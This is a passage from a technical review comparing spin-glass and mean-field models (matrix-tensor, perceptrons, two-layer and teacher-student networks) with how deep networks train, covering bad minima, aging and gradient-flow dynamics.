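| $1/\Delta_2$ | $\theta$ | Separate eigenvalue at the threshold | Exponentially many bad minima | Gradient flow |
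|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | None | Yes | Stays at the threshold |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | None | Yes | Stays at the threshold |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | −0.02 | Yes | Pauses near the threshold, then reaches the global minimum |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | −0.10 | No | Does the same after a shorter pause |

In the surprising case, 2.3, deeper bad minima have a larger shift $t$, which keeps even the separate eigenvalue above zero, so they remain true minima. They do no harm because a random start almost never lies in their basins of attraction. Their number grows exponentially with system size, but it is large only in very large systems. By the paper's formula it grows as about $e^{0.0006N}$, which gives only a handful for 2,000 variables but about $10^{16}$ for 65,535, a size that the team simulated.

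The same condition, $\theta=1$, also follows from the equations of motion. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues added a tiny overlap with the signal to the aging solution of the glass and calculated when that overlap would grow. Their result agrees with earlier numerical estimates. Neither derivation is rigorous, and the second assumes that an aging system gradually loses memory of its past, which Lang and colleagues doubt for mixed energies like this one.

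Gradient flow is also not the best method for this problem. With $\Delta_3=1$, it needs $1/\Delta_2$ above 2, while approximate message passing, the best known algorithm, needs only $1/\Delta_2$ above 1.

A similar escape occurs in phase retrieval, a simple neural-network problem where the task is to recover a hidden vector from measurements that have lost their signs. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) describes a run with 2,048 variables in which the training loss quickly levelled off at the threshold. At about iteration 1,210, the smallest eigenvalue separated from the rest, and the weights then converged towards the hidden vector.

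A hidden signal cannot fully explain how deep networks train, because they also fit random labels. Without its signal, the matrix-tensor model is an ordinary glass, and its descent stalls. Even with the signal, the model's global minimum is generally a single point, so under thermal noise the system would fluctuate around it and the MSD would level off permanently, whereas the weights of an overparameterised network keep moving.

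### Constraints that leave room to move

Fitting random labels calls for a model with many perfect solutions and no hidden rule. The perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, is the simplest. In its spherical version, $N$ weights $w$ of fixed total length must satisfy $\alpha N$ random constraints:

$$h_\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,w\cdot\xi_\mu-\kappa\;\ge\;0$$

Each $\xi_\mu$ is a random input multiplied by its random label, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which the output must be on the correct side. The energy is half the sum of the squared violations, so it is zero when every constraint holds. It has the same form as the quadratic hinge loss in the thermal-noise experiments.

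*Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) distinguishes two phases. In the satisfiable phase, the lowest energy is zero and the solutions fill a certain volume. In the unsatisfiable phase, at least one constraint always fails, so the energy stays positive. A very large system changes sharply from one phase to the other at a particular value of $\alpha$.

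The margin $\kappa$ controls the shape of the solution region. With $\kappa=0$, each constraint keeps half of the sphere, and the region that satisfies all of them is convex. With $\kappa=-0.5$, each constraint cuts away a cap and keeps about 69% of the sphere. The region that satisfies all of them need not be convex, and the energy can have several minima.

Hwang and Ikeda (2019), in *Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm*, ran gradient descent without noise on perceptrons with 256 weights. With $\kappa=-0.5$, the energy fell exponentially to zero at 3, 4 and 4.25 constraints per weight but stayed positive at 5, with the transition at about 4.5. With $\kappa=0.5$, which makes the problem convex, the transition was at about 1 constraint per weight. The energy decayed in much the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from a smooth fall to zero whether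 the landscape is convex.

A successful run ends at the edge of the solution region, because no force pushes the weights any further in. Only the constraints the weights have just reached contribute to the Hessian there. If there are $0.6N$ of them, the other $0.4N$ directions are exactly flat. Near the transition the descent becomes very slow. Hwang and Ikeda trace this to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian, which separates from the others and shrinks much faster than it would if the constraints at the edge were unrelated.

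The spherical perceptron therefore has zero loss and many flat directions, like an overparameterised network. This experiment does not show whether its weights would also move like a network's. Hwang and Ikeda left aging for later work, and without noise the weights stop as soon as they reach the edge of the solution region. Weak thermal noise should carry them into the region, where they would diffuse freely until they reached its boundary.

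### Rare solutions that algorithms can find

A solution may exist but be too hard to find. The clearest case is the binary perceptron, whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Each randomly labelled example rules out half of the possible weight settings on average, so with 1,000 weights and 500 examples the average number of solutions is $2^{500}$. Zecchina and Perrupato give the limit as 0.833 examples per weight, beyond which a typical problem has no solution. Below that limit, typical solutions are isolated, meaning that getting from one to another requires changing a sizeable fraction of the weights at once.

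Baldassi and colleagues looked for exceptions by measuring what surrounds a solution. For a reference solution $\tilde w$, let $\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from it in a fraction $d$ of the weights. The local entropy is

$$S(d)=\frac{1}{N}\ln\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)$$

A setting of 1,000 binary weights has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ neighbours that differ from it in exactly ten weights. For a typical solution, none of these neighbours are solutions, but for a few rare solutions, exponentially many are. An ordinary average over all solutions misses these dense clusters because almost all solutions are isolated. The calculation therefore weights each solution by $\mathcal N^y$, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of neighbours that are also solutions. A larger $y$ gives more weight to solutions in dense clusters.

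Dense clusters exist at every $\alpha$ below the limit, but the calculation suggests that the densest ones are connected only up to about 0.77 and break apart above it. Zecchina and Perrupato report the conjecture that learning becomes hard above 0.77 even for clever algorithms, although solutions exist up to 0.833. The clusters form around solutions with a large margin, which remain correct after small changes to the weights or the inputs.

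In a related model, the first layer is random and fixed, and only the binary weights of the second layer are trained. Widening this network for a fixed dataset takes it through three phases. At first it has no perfect fit. Then perfect fits exist, but they are isolated or lie in separate clusters, and none of the tested algorithms found one. In a still wider network, the dense clusters merge and algorithms succeed. A perfect fit can therefore exist at widths where training does not find it, which agrees with the evidence that full-batch descent can leave a network in a bad minimum on data it could have fitted.

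These results describe where solutions lie, but not how an algorithm reaches them. Because the weights are binary, the loss has no slope or curvature, so there is no direct counterpart to the Hessian of a deep network. Zecchina and Perrupato warn that the situation can become more complicated with continuous weights.

### From many weights to one random process

Dynamical mean-field theory is the general method behind the Cugliandolo-Kurchan equations, and it applies to networks too. The influence of all the other weights on a single one again reduces to a random force and a delayed response to its own past. In the simplest case, a typical weight follows

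$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\int_0^t G(t,s)\,w(s)\,ds+\zeta(t),\qquad \langle\zeta(t)\,\zeta(s)\rangle=D(t,s)$$

The memory $G$ and the correlation $D$ of the random force depend on the correlation and response functions of the weights. One can solve the problem by guessing those two functions, computing $G$ and $D$ from them, simulating the single weight, and measuring its correlation and response. If the measured functions differ from the guess, they become the next guess. The solution is self-consistent once they agree. The same method applies to other models, with different formulas for $G$ and $D$.

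Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, applied this method to networks with $K$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and each label depends on its input along one hidden direction, plus noise. The main example has 0.3 training examples per weight. The error on each training example is a complicated random function of all the weights. Montanari and Urbani replaced this function with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance.

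If all the output weights $a_i$ start equal, the hidden units behave alike on average, so it is enough to track a unit's correlation with its own past and with other units, its alignment with the hidden direction, and its output weight. The results closely matched simulations of two-layer networks trained with SGD, despite the Gaussian approximation.

When the output weights start small, training separates into stages:

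| Time since the start | What happens |
|---|---|
| Of order 1 | The units align with the hidden direction, and the errors on training and new data fall together |
| Between 1 and $K$ | The training error falls slowly, while the error on new data stays about the same |
| Of order $K$ and beyond | The training error goes to zero, the error on new data rises, and the alignment is lost |

At a fixed number of examples per weight, overfitting therefore begins later in wider networks.

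Training on pure noise gives the most useful comparison with a glass. If the output weights are fixed at $\gamma\sqrt K$, gradient flow reaches zero training error only when $\gamma$ is above a critical value, and otherwise it stalls at a positive error. If the output weights can change, they grow slowly until $\gamma$ is close to the critical value, where the training error vanishes. All the other variables adjust quickly, so the error stays close to the level at which it would stall for the current $\gamma$. The growth of the output weights keeps lowering that level, so the network escapes the stall without any noise in the dynamics to carry it over a barrier.

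A spin glass also appears within this theory. If the output weights start small and the labels are pure noise, then at times of order $\sqrt K$ each hidden unit moves like a mixed spherical spin glass. The units affect one another only through the shared size of the output weights. The training error hardly changes during this stage, so the spin glass describes this stage but not the descent to zero loss.

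Proofs cover much shorter times than these calculations do. Montanari and Urbani prove that overfitting stays small at times much shorter than $K^{1/4}$, whereas their theory predicts that it begins at times of order $K$. Their proof that simpler equations describe the first stage holds only up to a time that grows as $(\ln K)^{1/3}$. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) notes that precise mean-field descriptions of gradient descent essentially cover a fixed stretch of time. This limitation matters most late in training, which is when aging ends.

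In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) studied networks whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension, with a number of examples that grows as the square of that dimension. The hidden units square their inputs, so the output depends on the weight matrix $W$ only through the product $WW^T$. Mixing the hidden units by a rotation leaves this product unchanged, so a network with 100 independent units has 4,950 exactly flat directions. The 3-spin model has no such symmetry.

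Martin and colleagues find that gradient flow with weight decay reaches the global minimum if the network is wide enough, and that the required width can be smaller than the input dimension. Narrower networks end at higher losses. This result assumes that the motion settles into a steady state, so it isn't evidence that aging stops. The paper also derives separate equations for an aging solution.

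### Bad minima without a glass

A solvable network can have bad minima without resembling a spin glass. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) consider a "student" network with $K$ ReLU hidden units that learns to imitate a "teacher" with $M$. The student has unlimited Gaussian data, so its loss is the average error over all possible inputs. This loss depends only on the dot products among the two networks' weight vectors, so finding its stationary points reduces to solving a small set of exact equations.

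A student of the same width as its teacher often gets stuck. The bad minima form families, each with a particular number of student units that point the opposite way from a teacher unit. A simple identity suggests how such a reversed unit can survive:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$$

A reversed unit produces an error that is linear in the input. The other units can cancel much of this error by tilting slightly, and after that the gradient no longer turns the reversed unit around.

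Huang and colleagues followed students from 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 units. Students with 17 or 18 units ended at a few distinct loss levels, close to those the equations give. With 19 units, the bad minima largely disappeared and the final losses were concentrated near zero. Extra width first removes the families of minima with few reversed units, and some of the other families can persist.

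The minima of the 3-spin model fill a narrow band of energies, while the student network's minima have separate loss levels and an identifiable cause. Adding two units to the student removed most of the problem in this example. This gives the student more units than the teacher, but not more weights than examples. With unlimited data, the student has no fixed set of examples to memorise, so the result does not explain how networks fit random labels.

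### Which network findings do these models reproduce?

| Model | Reaches the lowest loss | Aging stops | No plateau in the MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiked matrix-tensor | Yes, if the signal is strong enough | Partly: the aging solution becomes unstable | Not shown |
| Spherical perceptron | Yes, zero in the satisfiable phase | Not shown | Not shown |
| Binary perceptron | Yes, with suitable algorithms and few enough examples | Not shown | Not shown |
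| Two-layer network of Montanari and Urbani | Yes, zero if the output weights can grow | Not shown | Not shown |
| Quadratic network | Yes, if wide enough | Assumed in the main result | Not shown |
| Two-layer ReLU network with unlimited data | Often, if wider than the teacher | Not shown | Not shown |

The stall above the lowest energies is therefore a property of the pure $p$-spin model, not of mean-field theory as a whole. Whether mean-field models can explain the findings about motion is still open, partly because most of these calculations use gradient flow, under which the weights stop moving at zero loss. A direct test would add batch noise to the equations for two-layer networks and compute the MSD from several waiting times after the training error is negligible. The equations would have to stay accurate for much longer than anyone has yet proved.

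All six models are also much simpler than a deep network trained on photographs or text. They have at most two layers of trainable weights, their randomness is Gaussian, and the target is either pure noise or a simple hidden rule. Real inputs are strongly correlated, and each layer of a deep network learns while the other layers change the signals it receives. The difference is visible in the curvature, where Huang and Deng note that the bulk of a trained network's Hessian spectrum has heavier tails than the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for independent random data.
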